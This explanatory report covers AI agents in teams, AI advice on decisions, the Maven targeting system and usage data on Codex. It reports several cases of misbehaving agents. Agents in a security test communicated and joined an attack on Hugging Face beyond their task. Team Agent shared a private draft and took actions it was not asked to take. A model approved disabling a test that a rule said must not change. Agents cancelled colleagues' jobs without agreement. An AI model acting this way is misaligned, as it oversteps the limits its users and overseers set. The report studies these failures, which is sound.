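Models that noticed such a need usually acted on it. In a closer study of six models, they acted in 73 of the 76 runs where they noticed the need, and they had not noticed it in 88 of the 91 failures. Three of the strongest models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on a quiet simulated workday but only 72 percent on a busy one. The counts of noticing depend on what the models wrote, so a model that noticed a need without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Even so, the results suggest that the agent in the clinic would have warned the receptionist if it had made the connection.

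Conflict produced the opposite pattern. In these tasks, the model and a teammate divide supplies that each values differently, and the aim is the split worth the most to both sides together. Wu and colleagues report the results for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as a group:

| Situation | Runs in which leading models reached the best split |
|---|---|
| Alone, with both sides' needs in view | 100% |
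| With an ordinary teammate | 84% |
| With a teammate who pushes, adds guilt and threatens to leave | 14% |

The models asked about the pushy teammate's needs in 99 percent of runs, then accepted that teammate's weaker offer in 81 percent. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood, and the other group's leader wants the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 found the best split, worth 39 points in total, but accepted one worth 37 when the leader threatened to walk away.

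In Bratman's terms, the models were responsive but weakly committed to the joint result. This usually hurt the team only slightly, since the deals they reached still gave it about 95 percent of the best possible total. People have trouble with these negotiations too. Of 13 real pairs whose recorded negotiations became tasks in the benchmark, only one reached the best joint deal, though those people were bargaining for their own points. Accepting a worse deal can also be rational when the alternative is no deal. But models that did better on the other aspects of teamwork tended to do worse on commitment, which is more worrying, as is the finding that extra reasoning made models give in more often. For Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 90 to 96 percent.

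Leading models were much firmer about safety, passing at least 93 percent of tests in which a teammate pushed for a dangerous shortcut. But an inclination to help can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, although they had recognised that it was outside their task. Wu and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers.

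### One agent for a team, or one for each person

Companies now sell agents for settings like these, in two main arrangements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (23 June 2026) describes a version of Claude that joins Slack, a workplace chat program, as a member of the team. Each channel has one Claude, and anyone there can tag it to assign a task. Everyone can see what it is doing and pick up where the last person left off. It remembers relevant information from the channels it belongs to and can plan work for later.

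Anthropic says its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65 percent of its product team's code. That shows heavy use, but the agent could be writing all of that code on request rather than helping unasked. Anthropic's recommended team uses include turning a Slack thread into a polished document. OpenAI's workspace agents, introduced in April, also serve whole teams, for example by sending everyone a weekly report on sales or other figures.

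OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents announced in September, mostly belong to one person each. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them an extension of the user, though it also offers specialist versions for organisations. Dots can work through Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several Dots at once. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for its largest business customers.

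A shared agent must determine whose instructions to follow and what it may share with each person. A personal agent clearly works for one person, but its work also affects people who didn't choose it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts as one use. The other volunteers may have their own Dots, each working toward a different schedule.

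### An AI teammate on more than 20 real teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on agents shared among real colleagues. The researchers, all at Google, studied an agent called Team Agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It had its own account, and teams could give it the same access to chats, documents, code and bug reports as a human colleague. It could act when tagged or on its own initiative. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

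Team Agent produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams, choosing some who had a good opinion of the agent and some who had a bad one. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. Some co-authors had built Team Agent, but they had no part in the interviews or the analysis and saw only anonymised quotes.

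People used the agent, which one user called a "lifesaver", for a team's background work, such as summarising discussions, filing bugs, scheduling meetings and keeping track of changing projects. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the technical lead then approved the document. It also found a software bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

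Qadri and colleagues describe in detail how the agent went wrong. They did not set out to measure how many jobs it completed or how many it got right, so their study can't show whether the agent saved more work than it caused.

Many of the errors occurred because Team Agent assumed it was allowed to do anything it had access to do. One employee had left an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the agent posted the link for everyone, although the owner didn't want anyone to see it yet. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, although an executive wouldn't help to fix them.

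It also misjudged what the people it worked with were doing. It treated old notes as current facts and filled documents with comments that mistook differences between versions for contradictions. Developers arrived one morning to many notifications and lost time checking them. When people brainstormed, it created documents that nobody wanted. When they debated, it offered to arrange a meeting. One user pointed out that someone then had to decline a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had asked for.

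Team Agent weakened the mutual support that already existed in the team. When it reacted to a request for help, other people assumed that someone was handling the request, and the person who had asked got no help. The agent also sent people private messages about their tone, including one about a sarcastic joke it had taken seriously. Some users felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent.

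These reports come from a small group at one company, and Team Agent was designed to be unusually forward. A quieter agent might cause less trouble but would also find fewer lost documents. Users also disagreed about the same behaviour. When an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking, it privately asked that such feedback not be given in the channel. The lead was impressed, and one colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Other users wanted it never to act human.

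Calling an agent a teammate is weak evidence that it is one. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate called Team Agent in 17 student teams, warns that people who refer to an agent as a teammate have not necessarily accepted it. One team gave Team Agent a name and female pronouns, while a user on another team insisted that teammates are human.

### When each person has a separate agent

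Giving everyone their own agent avoids the question of whose orders a shared agent should follow, but it can leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), part of a research fellowship run by Anthropic, tested this in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In each scenario, several users wanted something from a limited shared resource. The paper compared a single agent that served everyone, called the coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

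Each of these agents had only its own user's request to fulfill, whereas the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result shared a goal. The requests didn't completely contradict each other, though, and a sensible compromise was available.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In three of them, Paliskara and colleagues scored results against the best possible outcome or as the share of patients handled successfully:

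| Setting | Model | Separate agents that could exchange messages | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for merging code | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal, booking or trip. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did.

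The teams failed in different ways. In one computing scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but they shared a budget of 100 million. Someone had to decide which jobs mattered most, but usually nobody did. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Without messages, the teams failed almost completely, and Opus 5 reached 7 percent of the best possible value.

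Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score measures the total value of finished work, and an agent can raise that total by cancelling a colleague's less important job without asking. A group's results are therefore not a reliable test of whether its members collaborated.

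In the clinic, each urgent patient needed an appointment before a deadline. The calendar was full, so the agent had to reschedule a routine patient and notify that person. Information about the urgent patient sometimes arrived over several calls, for instance from a relative. Missing information explained only part of the failures. In 80 percent of the cases of this kind that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving anyone, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waiting list or suggest the emergency department. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 percent) than with them (69.5 percent), probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

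The personal assistants' main problem was timing. The special request reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of team runs. But the software held new messages until the agent's next turn, so the request was in the model's input when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. With every model, an agent made a change that went against the request in at least 65 percent of runs, such as removing the requested item. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, though a Claude model judged this and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

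A single coordinator receives every request, so it never has to ask what another user wants, and nobody can object that it favours its own user. Real groups often can't arrange this. Colleagues planning a lunch might accept a shared agent, but patients competing for an appointment might not want one agent to have all their medical details, and a shop and a courier in a dispute are unlikely to agree to share one.

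### Would better roles and instructions be enough?

A developer could reply that these agents only lacked clear roles. Human newcomers also need to learn who decides what, and people can write that down for an agent. Some results in *Worse Together* support this. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for the Opus 5 team and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for the Sonnet 5 team. Both teams then beat the coordinator's original score, although the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

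A different fix worked in the other settings, and sometimes the same fix failed:

| Setting | What helped | What helped less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | An extra agent in charge, told to rank jobs by value | The same arrangement in teams of 16, which stayed behind the coordinator |
| Merge queue | Telling every agent the order of priority and which change to drop | Adding a leader made little further difference for Opus 5 |
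| Clinic | Stricter booking instructions | Direct messages between Opus 5 agents |
| Group orders | Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages | Putting one agent in charge of checkout; written rules against overriding others |

The group orders are the hardest case for the reply. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs without changes, 45.5 percent succeeded the second time. With a designated leader, barely more did, at 47.4 percent. Blocking checkout while messages were unread raised the figure to 73.1 percent. An agent can't respect a request it hasn't read, even when instructed to, so here the software had to change.

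Models also don't always follow a clear instruction. In one of Wu and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's instructions forbade any change to the project's tests. When a teammate switched off a faulty test and asked for approval, the model approved the change in all three runs. It refused every time when switching off a check could have harmed someone. The model was apparently judging for itself whether breaking the rule mattered. A good colleague sometimes has to do this, but it means a written role can't fully guarantee how a model will behave.

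Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, says nobody on his team knew whether Claude Tag was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator. It took orders from everyone, started threads and generated a lot of material. Mollick expects better organisation and prompting to help, but he thinks the deeper difficulty is that models still don't weigh social situations as people do. In his view, they are better at identifying what one person needs than who gets to decide, or what might embarrass someone in front of colleagues. The evidence here is one team's experience and the Google findings, and neither source compared teams that had agreed on a role for their agent with teams that hadn't.

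The Google study shows why such rules are difficult to write. To protect privacy, the developers stopped Team Agent from using anything it learned in private conversations when it worked in group chats. Some users then found it less useful, because a good project manager regularly acts on things heard in private without repeating them. To let the agent use some private information, the developers would have to specify what it could use, and one participant noted that even engineers sometimes couldn't agree on what to share. Users suggested a code of conduct for agents, and some preferred to start with easy tasks and let the agent earn more freedom, as a new employee would. One team kept its agent to low-stakes work in an internal chat, where mistakes were easy to correct.

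The successful instructions in *Worse Together* also came after the researchers had studied how the agents failed. A company can likewise add a rule after each mistake, telling its agent first not to share drafts, then not to tag executives. Each rule makes the agent more useful, but Bratman's third condition, mutual support, covers needs that nobody has listed yet. A fair test of whether instructions had produced mutual support would use a situation that the people who wrote them hadn't thought of.

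Someone must also have the authority to give the instructions. The clinic's manager can give the same order of priority to every agent that works for the clinic, but not to patients' and suppliers' agents, which take their instructions from someone else.

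## Assistance with higher-level decisions

A higher-level decision is a choice about goals, priorities, money or people that constrains many later tasks. Setting an order of priority for the clinic's agents is a small example, since it might take the manager a minute but affects every job the agents do afterwards. Unlike an order for gloves, which constrains almost nothing, a decision to open a second treatment room means someone has to buy a dental chair and an X-ray machine, hire a dentist and find the extra rent.

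A decision's cost is a poor guide to its level. Once the clinic has approved the second room, buying the chair is an expensive but routine purchase. Letting an agent reorder supplies without asking costs nothing up front, but it is a higher-level decision because it determines how the clinic will make hundreds of later purchases.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

When a company says that AI helps with its decisions, the AI could be doing anything from drawing a chart to choosing which factory to close. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

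An AI system informs a decision if it only gathers and analyses information. It recommends a decision if it also proposes a choice but leaves a person to make it. It makes the decision if its choice takes effect without anyone else choosing.

| Function | Sales forecast | Insurance approval | Plant closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | AI collects past orders and prices | AI reads the claim, the policy and the photographs | AI collects costs and orders from each plant |
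| Analysing it | AI predicts next quarter's sales | AI estimates whether the policy covers the damage | AI compares what closing each plant would save |
| Selecting a decision | A manager sets production | AI approves claims below a limit, and a clerk handles the rest | Directors choose, perhaps from a shortlist that AI drew up |
| Acting on it | Staff order materials | AI pays the customer | Managers negotiate with staff and sell the site |

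A system's degree of automation is a poor guide to the level of the decisions it affects. The insurance system performs all four functions for small claims, but each approval affects one customer, and people made the higher-level decision of where to set the limit. Closing a plant constrains far more, even if the AI only compares costs.

A system can also shape a decision that people formally make. If a manager always matches production to the forecast, the forecast effectively sets production. If the AI's comparison of three plants omits the option of running all of them for fewer hours, the directors may never discuss that option.

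### Trials of AI advice to managers and entrepreneurs

The best evidence on whether AI advice improves decisions comes from randomised trials. In one such trial in Kenya, researchers gave half of 640 small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. The businesses included food sellers, farms and car washes. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and four fifths of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

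*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But revenues and profits rose by 15 percent for owners who had been doing well and fell by nearly 10 percent for those who had been struggling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. If the two groups were equally large and started with equal earnings, the overall gain would be only about 2.5 percent, which is hard to detect in businesses whose revenues vary from week to week.

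The researchers think the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to reject them. If they are right, an adviser is most likely to harm the people who most need one. A newer model would presumably give bad advice less often than GPT-4 did in 2023, but its users would still have to recognise it.

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a 2026 trial with 976 managers recruited online, compared two kinds of AI adviser. All the managers learned the same method for thinking through a strategic problem, which involves stating a theory of how a business will create value, then testing and revising it. One group worked without AI, another could chat with GPT-4o, and a third used Aristotle, a system in which specialised agents guide the user through the method. The full version of Aristotle has ten agents, but the trial used a simpler one with three.

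Both kinds of AI made managers more confident in their theories. According to expert ratings, only GPT-4o improved the theories on average, and only modestly. Aristotle improved the work of experienced managers without inflating their confidence. Highly educated managers, such as those with PhDs, became more confident, especially with Aristotle, but their theories were no better.

These differences between groups are less certain than the averages, because comparing enough groups will turn up some differences by chance. The experts also judged written theories that no business had put into practice. Still, the rise in confidence is a practical problem, because managers who feel surer after consulting an AI system may take that feeling as evidence that the advice was good, and in this trial it often wasn't.

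The newest trial used AI for practice rather than advice. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (November 2026) reports that 36 students who practised with Vantage, an AI tool, scored 67.6 percent on their final business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for 16 students who did not. If practice had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance just under 5 percent of the time. With only 16 students in the comparison group, a few unusually weak plans could account for much of the gap. Practice might avoid the problem found in Kenya if it improves people's own judgement, but the trial did not follow the students into business.

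### Choosing which research to pursue

Research groups also make higher-level decisions, such as which project to pursue, and a poor choice can waste months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after the discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

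Anthropic's Fable 5 did best in August 2026, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77 percent of the time. Guessing would average 50 percent, but with so few pairs a guesser could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60, and every other model scored within that range. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. Two months earlier, however, Astra's predecessor had been among the strongest models at professional assignments.

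Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions, like the researchers', said not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5's choice matched the researcher's 69 percent of the time. A company using a model to compare plans could therefore run each comparison in both orders and leave out the original brief, at least for a first reading.

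The human figure of 77 percent also needs careful interpretation. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The test includes only cases that people found clear, so nobody knows how people or models would do on the rest. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up provided enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

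*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, does let people and models carry out their ideas, and it gave a different result. Experts and AI systems had to choose which experiments to run, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts. The 24 experts had research experience in the subject of their tasks and were paid for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. People and models had the same computing budget, the same time and the same AI model to write their code.

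The two tests require different kinds of judgement. Someone choosing experiments can see the result of the last one before picking the next, whereas the proposals in TASTE have to be judged without that kind of feedback. Many higher-level business decisions are more like TASTE, since directors learn whether closing a plant was wise only after closing it.

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) covers an earlier stage, when researchers come up with ideas. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals usually matched the papers' general topics but seldom their specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the models' proposals below the published papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

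That comparison favours people, because failed ideas often go unpublished. But the pattern matters for anyone who reads AI-written plans, because managers often treat careful presentation as a sign of careful thought, and a model can produce a well-presented plan that is poorly thought out.

### When a team of agents writes the plan

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether having several agents criticise each other's advice helps catch plans that are profitable but harmful. The researchers, from Anthropic, the research fellowship MATS and the Constellation Institute, gave 12 simulated tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", which are teams of agents with different roles working toward a common goal.

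Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on real cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants a plan to increase its market presence and profit margins. The researchers based this task on Countrywide Financial, which pursued the same aims through discriminatory lending. Choosing a lending plan is a higher-level decision because it affects every customer who later applies for a loan.

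A team might include a research director, a cost specialist and an "intern" that searched the web, all communicating by email. AI graders scored each plan's business value by the standards of a consulting competition, and its ethics against Anthropic's published document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 wrote plans that scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than those of a single agent running the same model. For the bank, teams produced both the most effective plans and the least ethical ones.

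| Consulting task, ethics score from 1 to 7 | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the use of a social media service | 6.53 | 3.41 |
| Increasing sales of a painkiller | 5.16 | 3.42 |

Single agents refused to write a plan more often than teams did, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Shen and colleagues found that this explained only about 22 percent of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which came from a team also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

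The two software tasks produced the same pattern. In one, the AI had to recommend news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. Teams won more views by recommending more false stories. In the other, the AI had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Teams lowered the cost per patient by missing more cases of sepsis.

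The problem was partly poor coordination. A single agent with the whole task considered the ethics explicitly, whereas an agent that only made financial projections usually did not. Some agents in the consulting teams did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The bank's directors could still have rejected the resulting plan, but it was polished and gave no sign of the objections that might have prompted them to do so.

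The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. These figures are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | How far teams' ethics scores fell below single agents', Opus 4.1 | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The teams' business advantage in the consulting tasks also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. With the newer model, a company that used a team would get only slightly less ethical results and slightly better business results.

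Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and teams running GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that teams of these models may do better. This still needs testing, because in the news task Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in teams, but its teams remained just as far behind the single model.

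### AI systems that run a business

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. It decided what to sell and at what price, and dealt with customers through Slack. Unlike a model that only writes a consulting plan, it also had to deal with the results of its decisions. It started a special-order service after an employee suggested one, and it refused requests for harmful goods.

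Claudius showed poor commercial judgement, and its shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

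The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models ran the shop, and Claudius gained more tools, including software for tracking customers. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the project added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. However, The Decoder reported that people could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal problems.

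Because Anthropic kept changing the set-up, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from better tools. Many of the customers were employees of an AI company who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which is a harder test than most shops face. But the shop had no rent to pay or staff to manage.

Claudius chose the shop's products and prices, but Anthropic made the decision that most affected the shop's future. Anthropic had Claudius expand to other cities because employees there felt left out. An agent can therefore run a business day to day while its owners make the higher-level decisions.

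In an older simulation, an AI did make those decisions. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school had GPT-4o play a chief executive in a computer model of the American car industry and compared it with 344 people, a mix of students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. GPT-4o did better than the people on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. That weakness matters more in a chief executive than in a clerk, because a company can write rules in advance for routine situations.

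Well-documented cases of an agent controlling a real project's budget are hard to find. The scenarios in *Worse Together* come close, but the budget was for computing and the users were simulated. Product makers are also cautious. Anthropic, for example, bans Duet from transferring money.

### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The most serious test of AI in decision-making so far has been in war. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in one interface. It took in more than 150 other data streams when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

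Maven was highly integrated by the definition used for office software, and it covered three of the four functions. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes it gathering the data, classifying possible targets and recommending weapons for each. People decided whether to fire. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* quotes Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, as saying that responsibility "always remains with the military organization".

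On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12, Military Times reported, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's grounds until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had its own website.

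*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military's records had not kept up with the change. People briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed the people who maintained the data, not the AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review also blamed old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

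These accounts can all be true. A person may have failed to update the record, Maven may have passed the record on as designed, and too few people may have been left to notice that the building was now a school. Connecting 150 data streams does not help if the relevant entry is ten years old and nothing prompts anyone to compare it with a recent image.

Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check Palantir's statement or the officials' accounts.

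Even less is known about Claude's role. According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's model to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. If so, a language model was used close to the decision to strike. But that report describes Maven in general, and no public record shows whether Claude ranked the school or wrote anything about it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

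The speed of the campaign doesn't show whether anyone checked the targets properly, though people often take it as proof that nobody did. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, and some checks may have taken place before the war. If each check took half an hour, the whole list would need 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock, which the military could have managed. The reported staffing cuts are stronger evidence, because they bear on whether enough people were available to do the checks.

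Maven is also a hard case for the definition of a higher-level decision. Choosing a target is among the gravest decisions a person can make, but it doesn't constrain many later tasks the way the war's aims or pace do. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who now studies technology and conflict, addresses this difference in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says the targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. Strikes had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and the war was still going on in late November.

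### Testing whether a system influenced a decision

One can judge how much an AI system matters by asking whether the decision would have been different without the system, and who could have overruled it. Knowing that a human makes the final decision is not enough, because that is equally true with Maven, Aristotle or a spreadsheet.

A company can measure how much AI advice changes the decisions it makes often. Suppose a manager writes down a provisional answer to each of 40 funding requests from different departments, then reads the AI's recommendations and changes ten answers. Some of those changes might have come from looking at the requests a second time. If a second manager reviews 40 similar requests twice without AI and changes four answers, the AI probably accounts for about six of the first manager's ten changes. The company would still have to track the results to learn whether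 those six changes were improvements.

The company should also check whether the advice helps some managers and harms others, because those effects can cancel out in an average, as they did in Kenya.

A company closes a particular plant only once, so its directors can't run such an experiment. But they can record their views and the options they are considering before they see the AI's analysis. If the analysis leads them to drop an option, the record will show it.

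A system can also change how many decisions people make without changing any individual decision. Someone with the same outdated record could have chosen the school as a target without Maven. But International Business Times cites Palantir's chief technology officer as saying that AI let the military carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts. At a slower pace, the school might have come up for attack weeks later, or an analyst might have had time to look at a newer picture.

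A person needs three things to overrule a system: the authority to refuse, enough time to consider the case, and information that the system didn't supply. The struggling shopkeepers in Kenya had complete authority over their businesses but lacked the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. The commanders who approved the strike on Minab also had the authority, but the public does not yet know how long they spent on that target or whether anyone showed them a recent image of the site.

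## How widely connected and multi-agent AI is used

Maven, Google's Team Agent and the shop that Claudius ran are individual cases, so they can't show how many organisations work this way. Estimates of how common such systems are range from under 1 percent to more than half, depending on whom researchers survey and what they count as use.

### Four kinds of evidence

Usage logs are the best evidence of what people do with AI because they record requests and tool calls as they happen, without relying on anyone's memory. But a log covers only one company's products. That company usually decides who may study the log, and it benefits if use appears to be growing. Logs also seldom show whether the work was good.

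Counts of published and downloaded tools come second. Outsiders can collect these counts, which cover agents from many developers but exclude whatever companies build privately.

Surveys of engineers who build agents are the third-best measure of how widespread agents are, because researchers mostly reach people in their own networks. These surveys are the best source on how a system works internally, such as whether its steps follow a fixed order and who checks the results.

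Executive surveys are the weakest evidence of how widely these systems are used. Executives can describe a whole organisation, which logs cannot, but they may not know how their staff use the tools. Their answers are also hard to compare, because "scaled" can mean three agents at one company and three hundred at another. Consultancies and AI vendors, which sell help with adopting AI, often sponsor these surveys.

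People's own estimates of the benefits also tend to be too high. METR (2026) found that respondents to its May survey thought AI had roughly doubled the value of their work by March. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Each kind of evidence would show the dental clinic's purchasing agent differently. An AI company's log would contain the agent's six tool calls. A download count might not include it, because the clinic can use connectors that run on other companies' servers. The engineer who set up the agent could explain that the manager approves each order, while the clinic's owner might report in a survey that the clinic had deployed agents in purchasing.

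### Who uses OpenAI's Codex

Some of the most detailed usage logs come from Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming. People now also use it for documents, data analysis and messages. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. Four of the paper's six authors work for OpenAI, and OpenAI paid the other two as contractors.

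| Measure, for periods ending 11 June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People active on ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that the two products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran agents in parallel that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

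The 17.3 percent is a share of the people at OpenAI's business customers who used ChatGPT or Codex that month. It leaves out employees who used neither and those who prefer a competitor's agent. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June, so the share may well be higher by now.

The number of Codex users is also only a rough measure of how many people use agents. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 percent of exchanges with Codex involved at least one tool, but so did 21.9 percent of exchanges with ChatGPT. The count therefore leaves out people whose chatbot searched the web or ran code, and includes some who only asked Codex a question.

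Codex's share of the text is much larger than its share of users. Among organisational users, the average Codex user generated roughly ten times as much text with Codex as the average person did with ChatGPT. But agents produce text at every step, including tool requests that nobody reads, so Codex's share of the text exaggerates how much of people's work has moved to agents.

At companies where OpenAI had good data on job titles, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's text but 88.3 percent of all the text that engineers generated. The figures differ because the first counts every engineer equally, while the second gives more weight to engineers who generate more text. For example, if three engineers each generate 1,000 tokens with ChatGPT and a fourth generates 22,000 with Codex, Codex's share is 25 percent for the average engineer and 88 percent for the group. The second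 figure alone would give the impression that nearly all engineers had switched to Codex.

Outside technical jobs, use was much lower. Codex produced 15.2 percent of the average data specialist's text and 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's. According to OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by early June, and about a fifth of them were knowledge workers other than developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of organisational users who weren't developers had grown 189-fold since August 2025, though from a small base.

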